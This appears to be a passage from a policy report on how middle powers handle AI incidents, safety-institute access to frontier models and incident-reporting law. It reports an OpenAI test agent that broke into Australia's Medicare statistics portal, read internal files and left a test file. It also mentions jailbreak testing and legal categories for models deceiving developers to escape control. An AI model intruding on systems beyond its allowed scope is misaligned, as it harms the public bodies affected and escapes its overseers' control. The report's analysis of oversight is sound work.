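The source of Australia's leverage is also uncertain. Australia is a rich market, but with 27 million people it is not a very large one. OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. AI companies want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train on books and music, and the intrusion brought more scrutiny to approvals for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the government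 also wants American developers to invest in Australia, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them. The case supports only the narrower claim that a middle power can get a cooperative company to explain an incident both sides already know about.

### What a mechanism would have had to supply

The delay is a better argument for a mechanism. But one rule would not have removed all of it, because the delay had three parts, each with a different cause.

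| Part of the delay | Length | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring by the developer; detection by the agency |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | A duty to notify, with a deadline |
| Email to prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed national contact point |

Under a 15-day deadline like Europe's, counted from 12 August, the email would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it came. If OpenAI had taken 48 hours, as it did for New South Wales, the email would have come by 14 August. Australia may be able to get faster notice through its own law, provided it can enforce that law against a company based abroad.

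The nine-day delay was Australia's own problem, which it can fix without a treaty. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents don't fit neatly under any hazard in the government's crisis framework, which gives each hazard a lead minister and a plan. It recommends a separate category and cites China's national guidelines, which set severity levels and a four-phase response. With such a category, the staff who opened the inbox might have known whom to call, though they would not have opened it any sooner.

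The longest part of the delay is the hardest to shorten, because no rule can make a company report what it hasn't noticed. An international mechanism might still have helped. OpenAI's review began partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. If governments had circulated a technical description of that attack in July, Services Australia could have searched its own records for similar activity. It's unclear whether it would have found anything, because the agent may have behaved differently in the two cases.

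Early warning would have been useful even though the agent did little harm, because anyone might have found the flaw in the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia did not learn of the portal's flaw for 83 days.

The intrusion was mild enough that it could also have fallen below the notification threshold of a mechanism that covers only grave harm. The Australian review recommends looking at ways to encourage reports of near misses too, such as legal protection for companies that come forward. Such measures would capture cases like this one, but they would mean some leniency towards the companies involved.

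### A smaller state in the same position

If the agent had instead entered the health ministry of a Pacific island state, OpenAI might well have sent the ministry the same email, since it volunteered its notice to Australia. The ministry would then have needed someone to read it, confirm the flaw and repair the server. Few small states have capacity comparable to Australia's for this work. Services Australia had a round-the-clock cyber operations centre and its own security testers. It also had the backing of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, which issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

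The island's prime minister could also announce the intrusion, and the embarrassment would do OpenAI some harm. But the prime minister would be less likely to reach Altman by phone, and the island's parliament would be less likely to question an executive in person. The island would probably have no data centres to approve either.

Small states may still benefit from what Australia did. Kwon's promise to notify affected parties immediately was not limited to Australians, so a ministry elsewhere might be notified sooner. But it is only a promise, and a small state would struggle to hold OpenAI to it. Australia could help by passing on what it learns. It is spending A$83.5 million between 2024 and 2028 on cyber capacity in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, with a focus on training Pacific public servants, and could send warnings about AI agents through the same programme.

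### Australia on the five tests

Australia was poorly informed until OpenAI wrote to it, and fairly well informed afterwards. It still depends on the company to explain why the agent acted as it did.

Australia had better technical means for repair than for detection. In 2026 the home affairs department advised agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix security basics first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This case is consistent with that advice, since Kwon described the breach as "not super sophisticated". But basic security would not let an Australian official test whether OpenAI's new monitoring works.

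Australia's weakest point was its authority. It could repair its portal, but it had no penalty ready for the company and no power to switch the system off. Barbados has demanded that power for all states. The review asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws.

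Australia can set its own rules but has no say in how OpenAI runs its tests in the United States, where this intrusion began. It has wide freedom to choose its own definitions and thresholds because it has accepted no international ones. The government is considering obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification, security controls throughout development and independent evaluation of their models. OpenAI has publicly supported mandatory reporting, which is the least demanding of these for a company that now says it will notify anyway. Independent evaluation would be more demanding because outsiders would need access to its models.

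## AI safety institutes and their access to frontier models

To evaluate a model independently, a government needs people who know how to test it and a developer willing to give them access. Britain offers the best evidence that a third country can get both, because its AI Security Institute has tested new American models before their public release. But in 2026 the American government interrupted foreign access to such models, first with a legal order and later, by most accounts, with a request.

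### What an institute does

An AI safety institute examines what a model can do, such as find weaknesses in software, and how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse. Most institutes have no power to approve or ban a model.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network. Its staff choose tasks that resemble a real attack, such as finding a planted flaw in a practice network. To try to get the model's best performance, they give it suitable tools, better instructions and more attempts, a step called capability elicitation. A tester who skips this step may conclude that a model is weak when it was only badly set up. The staff then score the results and read the logs to check how the model reached them.

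Safeguards need a separate test, which may require a different version of the model. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways around the model's refusals, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos lacks some of the safeguards. An institute with access only to Fable could study the safeguards but would learn less about what happens when they fail.

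An institute can often test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release. Testing before release allows the developer to fix any problems the testers find before anyone is exposed to them.

### From Bletchley to a network

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement at its launch in San Francisco on 21 November that year. The network has ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

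Both founders soon changed direction. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, which observers took as a sign that the institute would leave aside questions such as algorithmic bias. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so one member of the network is now supposed to resist rules that other members might write. In October 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

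The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name matches a narrower mandate. The network works on how to measure AI systems and leaves each government to decide how to act on the results. This narrower role may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

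Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, having just completed their first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, elicit a model's capabilities and keep logs. The guidance builds on a document by the American standards agency, NIST, but third countries have also contributed ideas. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than bare models. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help an attacker. France's advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test is meant to inform, and to run light tests before paying for deeper ones.

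### Three joint exercises

Members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, a pilot using Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent details missing from a text it was given. They found that small differences in set-up could change the scores, so two institutes could disagree about a model merely because they had configured it differently.

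Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. Testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. The participants concluded that testers need culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human graders.

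The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The testers ran tasks from public collections on both open and closed models. They concentrated on how to test agents, so the exercise is a poor guide to which agents are safe.

The second of the three exercises is the most useful to a third country. A Kenyan ministry that relied on English-language results could approve a chatbot whose safeguards work less well in Kiswahili, and American developers have less reason than Kenya to look for that problem. Testing in local languages has since been proposed at the UN too.

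The exercises probably influenced how members test, since the 2026 guidance covers model settings and scoring criteria, which had caused trouble in the earlier exercises. Any influence on decisions is harder to show. Members gained practice in measuring, but none took on a duty to delay, restrict or withdraw a model that did badly.

### Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and Kenya

The institutes in Asia and Africa differ widely in size and in their connection to the network.

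| State | Institute | Published resources | Part in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | At Nanyang Technological University; took its present role in May 2024 | S$10 million a year | Led the second exercise and half of the third |
| Japan | Founded February 2024, inside a government technology agency | About 23 people | Member since the launch |
| South Korea | Founded November 2024, inside a state research institute | Plans for 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff | Member; hosted the 2026 meeting |
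| India | Announced January 2025; spreads work among universities and other partners | Possible initial budget of 200 million rupees | Not a member |
| Kenya | Few public details | No published budget | The only African member |

Singapore shows that a small country can shape methods without hosting a leading developer. But it has a rich government and a strong university, so a poor country of the same size may not be able to do the same.

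India has built an institute without joining the network, so it has no formal part in the network's guidance. The institute is meant to use Indian data and reflect the country's many languages, and its planners favoured setting standards and identifying risks over regulation.

Kenya belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but has much less institutional capacity than the UK or the US. It joined before announcing what its own institute would look like. Kenyan participants can contribute knowledge of Kiswahili and local harms that the British and American institutes lack. They gain testing practice in return, but membership does not entitle them to test unreleased models.

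### What Britain has built

Britain gave its institute's predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (S$205 million), according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about 20 times the yearly funding for Singapore's institute, though the government did not say in the announcement how many years the money would cover.

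The institute has also hired specialists from the private sector, which pays better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Non-profit organisations around the world use its testing tools.

In 2026 the institute's staff tested Fable 5 before the model's launch in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute as a tester alongside the US government, private organisations and internal teams. Together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

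The AI Security Institute publishes some results that other countries can use. In one study, it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government without early access to closed models can use these figures to estimate how soon after a closed model's release anyone will be able to download a model with similar cyber skills.

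In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk of AI improving faster than people can control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Few governments outside the United States and China have their own specialists who can examine frontier models directly and then brief a leader.

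Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that Britain's institute has no legal power to compel access to companies' models and relies on the goodwill of developers. Developers can therefore withdraw the access they give. The EU, by contrast, can compel access under its AI Act, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work under legal agreements with the states they visit.

### The suspension of June 2026

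On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

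Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for every customer, including Americans. It had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones, according to the University of Surrey. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood it to be a method of jailbreaking Fable. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

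The order singled out no country, so it applied to allies and rivals alike. The EU's loss of access is the clearest on record. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it within days. The order's wording also covered British officials, although British testers had just helped examine Fable's safeguards. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Washington consulted them before deciding that the safeguards were inadequate.

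Foreign governments could protest the US suspension of Anthropic's models but could not appeal it. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had become a national security weakness. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister did not directly answer the security question and instead spoke of building British strengths. G7 leaders discussed how trusted allies might get access to advanced American models, according to teiss.

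The restrictions ended in two stages. About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement, and customers began to regain access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had been unavailable to the public for 18 days.

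The US government had also begun to influence access without formal orders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order issued about ten days before the Anthropic letter created a voluntary scheme in which the government previews certain models before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the threshold for inclusion is classified. A foreign institute therefore can't know which models it must wait for.

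### Britain loses access and regains it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. According to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it did not submit the model to the British institute for testing before release, but did give access to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

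The White House wanted to review new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Accounts differ on whether this was an order or a request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing their latest models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes a request. If it was only a request, Washington did not need export controls to end British access, because the companies complied without them.

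On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. The public evidence for the reversal is therefore thin. Neither government has announced an agreement that would prevent another interruption.

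Britain had some leverage because its institute finds flaws that developers would rather fix before launch. Britain is also a close American ally, and a minister could raise the matter in Washington. Those advantages may explain why Britain regained access in weeks. Kenya belongs to the same network but has less leverage, since it could not offer developers a comparable testing service.

Having a developer based in the country may not help much either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a research agreement with the institute, but it belongs to an American company. Butcher lists DeepMind's models among those Britain regained access to, which implies that Britain had lost access to them too.

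### Skill and consent

Supporters of joint testing can point to lasting benefits. A tester who has learned to elicit a model's capabilities or grade answers in Malay keeps that skill even if Washington ends access to US models. The tester can also use it on open-weight models without anyone's permission. If those models remain four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a skilled institute can study today's closed models indirectly by testing open-weight models with similar capabilities next year. That is too late to prevent the first harm, but early enough to protect many systems before the capability becomes widespread.

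The objection to the network is that its members learn to run tests designed by others on models they can access only with permission. The claim that others design the tests is too strong for Singapore, which led much of the joint testing, but about right for a member with no working institute. The network's guidance is based on American work, and Britain coordinates the network's activities. A developing country that follows the guidance saves years of effort but, as with any borrowed standard, may fail to measure local harms.

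The second half of the objection is hard to answer. British testers' skill did not keep the models available in June and September 2026. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to soften its criticism of that company. There is no public evidence that the British institute has done so, and its warning to Burnham was blunt, but the pressure could grow. The government announced in its latest budget a biosecurity programme that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

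As one remedy, the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of leaving access to commercial contracts. A guarantee could exempt allied institutes from sudden export controls or promise them access at the same time as American testers. The US would still have control, since it could refuse to sign or later invoke national security. But once it had signed, it would have to break a promise publicly to restrict access, which is harder than quietly making a request to a company.

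### What other states receive

A state outside the network can read the guidance, download the British institute's testing tools and use its published findings. It receives no private results and no warning if testers discover a dangerous flaw. Confidentiality is partly justified, because publishing full details of a jailbreak would help attackers as well as defenders. But it also means a health ministry outside the network may buy a product without knowing about a weakness that officials in London have already seen.

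On 30 November Burnham said he was opening up the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, as quoted in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. If that includes testing products at the request of governments such as Ghana's or Fiji's, it would help them more than most committee seats would. The announcement did not specify who could ask for help, who would pay or whether developers could object. The institute will also publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and most states do not belong to the G20. The offer could therefore give poorer countries technical help but still leave them with standards written in London.

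On the five tests, Britain, a smaller member and a non-member fare very differently.

| Test | Britain | A smaller member such as Kenya | A state outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Findings from its own tests before release, when developers allow them | Shared methods; no right to confidential results | Published findings only |
| Technical means | Strong, but dependent on access for closed models | Training and tools; few testers | Free tools, if it has people to use them |
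| Authority | No power to demand a model | None from membership | Unchanged |
| A say in the rules | Coordinates the network and drafts standards | A seat, with less expertise to support it | No seat |
| Room to differ | Free to set its own tests | Free to add local languages and harms | Free, though buyers may come to expect the network's methods |

Britain's weakest result is on authority, which it could improve without anyone's agreement by passing a law that makes early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Developers might respond by releasing models there later or not at all. The US government could also forbid them to comply, leaving British users to wait while the two governments argued. A smaller country that passed such a law would be more likely to lose the product, so it may gain more from an agreement with an institute that already has access.

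## Who defines an AI incident, and which laws use the definition

Testing institutes look for dangers before a model is released, but after release governments rely largely on reports of what has gone wrong. Companies seldom have to report events that fall outside the legal definition of an incident. The best-known international definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and is not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules outside the United States and China and found that only the European Union legally requires model developers to report serious incidents.

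### What a definition leaves out

Regulators can use incident reports to prevent repeats, spot new risks and check whether safeguards work, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Whether they get those reports depends partly on how the law defines an incident. Suppose an AI tool in a hospital recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a nurse notices in time. If the law counts only actual harm, the hospital doesn't have to report the error, and the health ministry may not learn of it until a nurse elsewhere misses the same error and gives the dose. If the law also counts near misses, the ministry can warn other hospitals the same week.

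Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU define incidents by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes events that nearly caused harm. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If an AI tool makes the same mistake in forty hospitals, one regulator may record one incident and another forty, so a country may learn little by comparing its total with a neighbour's.

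### The OECD's scale of harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's terms. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
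- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These categories cover more than their names suggest. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property, and hate speech and misinformation fall under the human rights category.

A serious AI incident involves a graver version of the same harms, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The hypothetical disruption at the hospital in Accra would not qualify, because the hospital recovered after turning patients away for two days. The event would be a serious incident only if a patient was seriously harmed or officials judged the harm to the community serious.

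An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This definition accounts for a country's size, which a fixed monetary threshold would not.

OECD staff wrote the definitions with the help of an expert group. Two of the group's four co-chairs came from the US government, one from the European Commission and one from a Slovenian research institute. The staff surveyed more than 30 existing frameworks, but they took much of their wording from the EU's draft AI Act, and their definition of "serious incident" follows the draft closely. A country that adopts the OECD's definitions therefore also adopts some of the EU's wording.

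A committee of OECD member governments approved the text in March 2024. States outside the OECD could take part in the drafting, and the published acknowledgments list a contributor from Brazil but nobody from an African government. A non-member can send an expert to argue for changes to the definitions, but it has no vote on the committee. It can more easily depart from the definitions domestically, because the OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

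### The monitor and the reporting form

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), it draws on reputable outlets, which it identifies using a ranking of web traffic. This favours harms that journalists at large outlets notice. The monitor will probably include a faked video of a film star but miss a Malawian farmer to whom a scoring system wrongly refuses credit, because neither the farmer nor a reporter may know that software made the decision. A country with few high-traffic outlets will therefore appear to have few incidents, and a ministry that set its priorities from the monitor would partly be adopting the concerns of richer countries.

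News reports also come late. The monitor could not have picked up the Medicare intrusion until the press reported it, three months after it happened. In 2025 the OECD planned to let anyone submit a case, which would help with both problems if people in poorer countries knew about the monitor and had time to use it.

Submissions are meant to follow a common reporting framework, a form with 29 fields that the staff chose from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory.

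| Subject | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Title; description; supporting material | Date; country |
| The AI system | How it was involved | Name and version; developer or deployer; task; autonomy; usage rights; any link to training data, the model or other AI systems |
| The harm | Severity; type | Amount; misuse; people affected; effect on human rights; related OECD principles |
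| The setting | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of use |
| The report | Who is submitting it | Action taken; steps to reproduce the fault; anything else |

A report can therefore be complete without naming the country, the product or the developer. A foreign regulator needs these facts most, because without them it can't tell whether its own hospitals use the same tool. A government may make more fields mandatory on its own form, but this doesn't improve the reports that others file. The form does have an "other" option for types of harm that its designers did not foresee.

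The Global Partnership on AI approved the form in December 2024. Its members include India and Brazil, which do not belong to the OECD, so both had more say over the form than over the definitions. Most African states belonged to neither body.

### The G7's Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework covers companies' general practices rather than particular incidents. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and launched the framework in February 2025, according to the OECD. Organisations that develop advanced AI voluntarily describe how they find and reduce risks and send their answers to the OECD, which publishes them.

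Any government can read these answers, and a ministry could use them to compare two suppliers. It would not learn from them that a product had failed last week, and companies face no penalty for not answering. The G7 governments control the text. Other states can join a group of "Friends" of the process, as sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues have done, but endorsing the text does not give them the power to amend it.

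### Europe's binding version

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers almost the same harms as the OECD's, but under the Act, companies that fail to report one can face fines. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days for other cases.

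Different rules apply to general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train a model, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Officials can apply this compute threshold before anything goes wrong, an advantage it shares with the fixed quantities of material that nuclear inspectors use. However, training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

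For these models, Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so the 15-day and two-day limits that Fortune reported are not in the article itself. A Code of Practice adds a staged schedule, but it binds only the companies that have signed it. Schwab and colleagues consider the missing deadline a weakness because it makes a breach hard to prove.

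Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines. OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows that at least one American developer takes the reporting duty seriously. The report is weak evidence about the Office's other powers, because a company that files voluntarily or on time gives the Office no reason to compel it.

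Schwab and colleagues cite two reasons to doubt those powers. The analyst Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and another researcher thinks the Office has too few resources for its mandate. Even though the Office is the strongest regulator outside the two leading countries, it relies partly on expertise from one of them. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI.

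### California, New York and South Korea

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
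- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that only the deception category applies before anyone comes to harm. The developer must report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

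An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Two American states have thus adopted the same definition without an international body. Because so many frontier developers work in California, that definition may affect what companies record about incidents everywhere.

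South Korea has gone further than other countries outside the EU in regulating developers, but its AI law contains no system for reporting incidents. Its Framework Act and a decree of January 2026 impose duties to assess and manage risk. To be covered, a model must reach the decree's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be well over the EU's threshold but would reach only half of Korea's. Separate voluntary guidelines ask Korean financial companies to tell their supervisor at once if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance AI that might fill part of the gap in incident reporting.

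### The Medicare intrusion under three definitions

The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal read internal files and left a small test file. It took no patient records, as far as anyone has found, and the portal kept working.

| Definition | Does the intrusion count? | Who must report it? | Which government hears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | As a hazard, and arguably as an incident | Nobody | None |
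| EU AI Act | Probably not | OpenAI, if it did count | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | OpenAI, if it did count | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Under the OECD's definitions, officials could reasonably record the intrusion as either a hazard or an incident. It was at least a hazard, because someone using the same flaw might have reached private data. It could also be an incident, because Services Australia had to pay staff to investigate and repair the portal, and financial loss counts as harm to property.

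The incident does not appear to meet the EU's definition, because nobody died, no infrastructure suffered irreversible damage and there is no known breach of anyone's rights. The Act might not have applied anyway, because OpenAI was testing an internal model and the damage was in Australia. The incident does not appear to meet California's definition either. The agent arguably got out of control, but it injured nobody. It got past an Australian website's restrictions, but nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

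The answers would change if the agent had done more harm. If it had copied patients' names, the EU's category for fundamental rights might have applied, though California's law still would not. If it had deleted medical records and a patient had died as a result, the event would have met the OECD's definition of a serious incident and, if the Act applied, the EU's. It would probably also have been a critical safety incident under California's law. But the last column of the table would stay the same, because a report about a death in Australia would go to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, and the Australian government would depend on them to pass it on.

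A rule could require warnings before harm occurs without covering every minor fault. *Designing escalation criteria* proposes requiring warnings when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. In the Medicare case, no single organisation could see both, since OpenAI had the agent's records and Australia had the portal. The time to act was arguably short, given how quickly attackers now exploit flaws. It is much less clear that severe harm was likely. Even an early-warning rule might therefore have missed this intrusion, so a government that wants to hear about such cases needs a lower reporting threshold for unauthorised access to public systems.

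### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues offer the best evidence so far on whether shared terms have led to national powers. Their sample consists of the EU and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026 researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. The researchers extracted most of the records with the help of an AI model and checked these against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

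The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Eleven jurisdictions, including France and Germany through EU law, had provisions in all four areas. But only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, were binding, and more than half of those came from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Incident reporting was the emptiest of the four areas.

| Provisions on reporting serious incidents | Number |
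|---|---|
| All provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting | 27 |
| Those with no stated consequence for failing to report | 19 |
| Those addressed to AI providers | 9 |
| Those addressed to providers, binding and in force | 3, all from the EU |
| Those with both a deadline and a consequence | 3: two from the EU, one for Brazil's courts |

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own. Having many AI rules does not make such a duty more likely. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions on general-purpose AI and none on incident reporting. Britain has 44, but the only reporting provision in operation calls for companies to have procedures for reporting incidents, not to report them.

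The study's design limits what can be concluded from these numbers. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so it doesn't represent all third countries, and it includes no low-income state. They counted only duties that follow serious harm, so a law that covers only near misses would be counted as no law. They also built their categories from EU, OECD and G7 texts. The EU therefore scores high partly because the categories came in part from its own law, though this can't explain why so few other provisions are binding.

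### Vocabulary without powers

So far, the OECD's definitions have mostly given governments shared terms rather than new powers. If they had done more, some states should by now have laws that use the definition of a serious incident, name an authority to receive reports, set a deadline and penalise failure to report. Outside the EU, the only provision in the study that comes close requires Brazil's courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

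This could change, because the OECD published its definitions only in 2024 and its form in 2025. Legislators have to decide what counts as an incident before they can require anyone to report it, so agreeing on a definition may be an early stage of lawmaking. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all have bills that would impose duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years, and experts told the researchers that Chile's was unlikely to go further in its present form.

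Where governments have power over AI incidents, it usually comes from a regulator's older authority over local organisations. India's cyber response agency has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations should report within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when they suspect someone has used a deepfake. In the Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence, although the guidance is not formally law.

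This helps a small state with no AI law, because it can add AI to a reporting duty that its banks or hospitals already have. But such duties still cover only the kinds of events they were written for, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone. The duties also fall on the local user of a system. Ghana's central bank can make a bank in Accra explain what its chatbot did, but the bank may not know why the chatbot did it, and the developer who might know is regulated in another country.

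### How far Europe's rules travel

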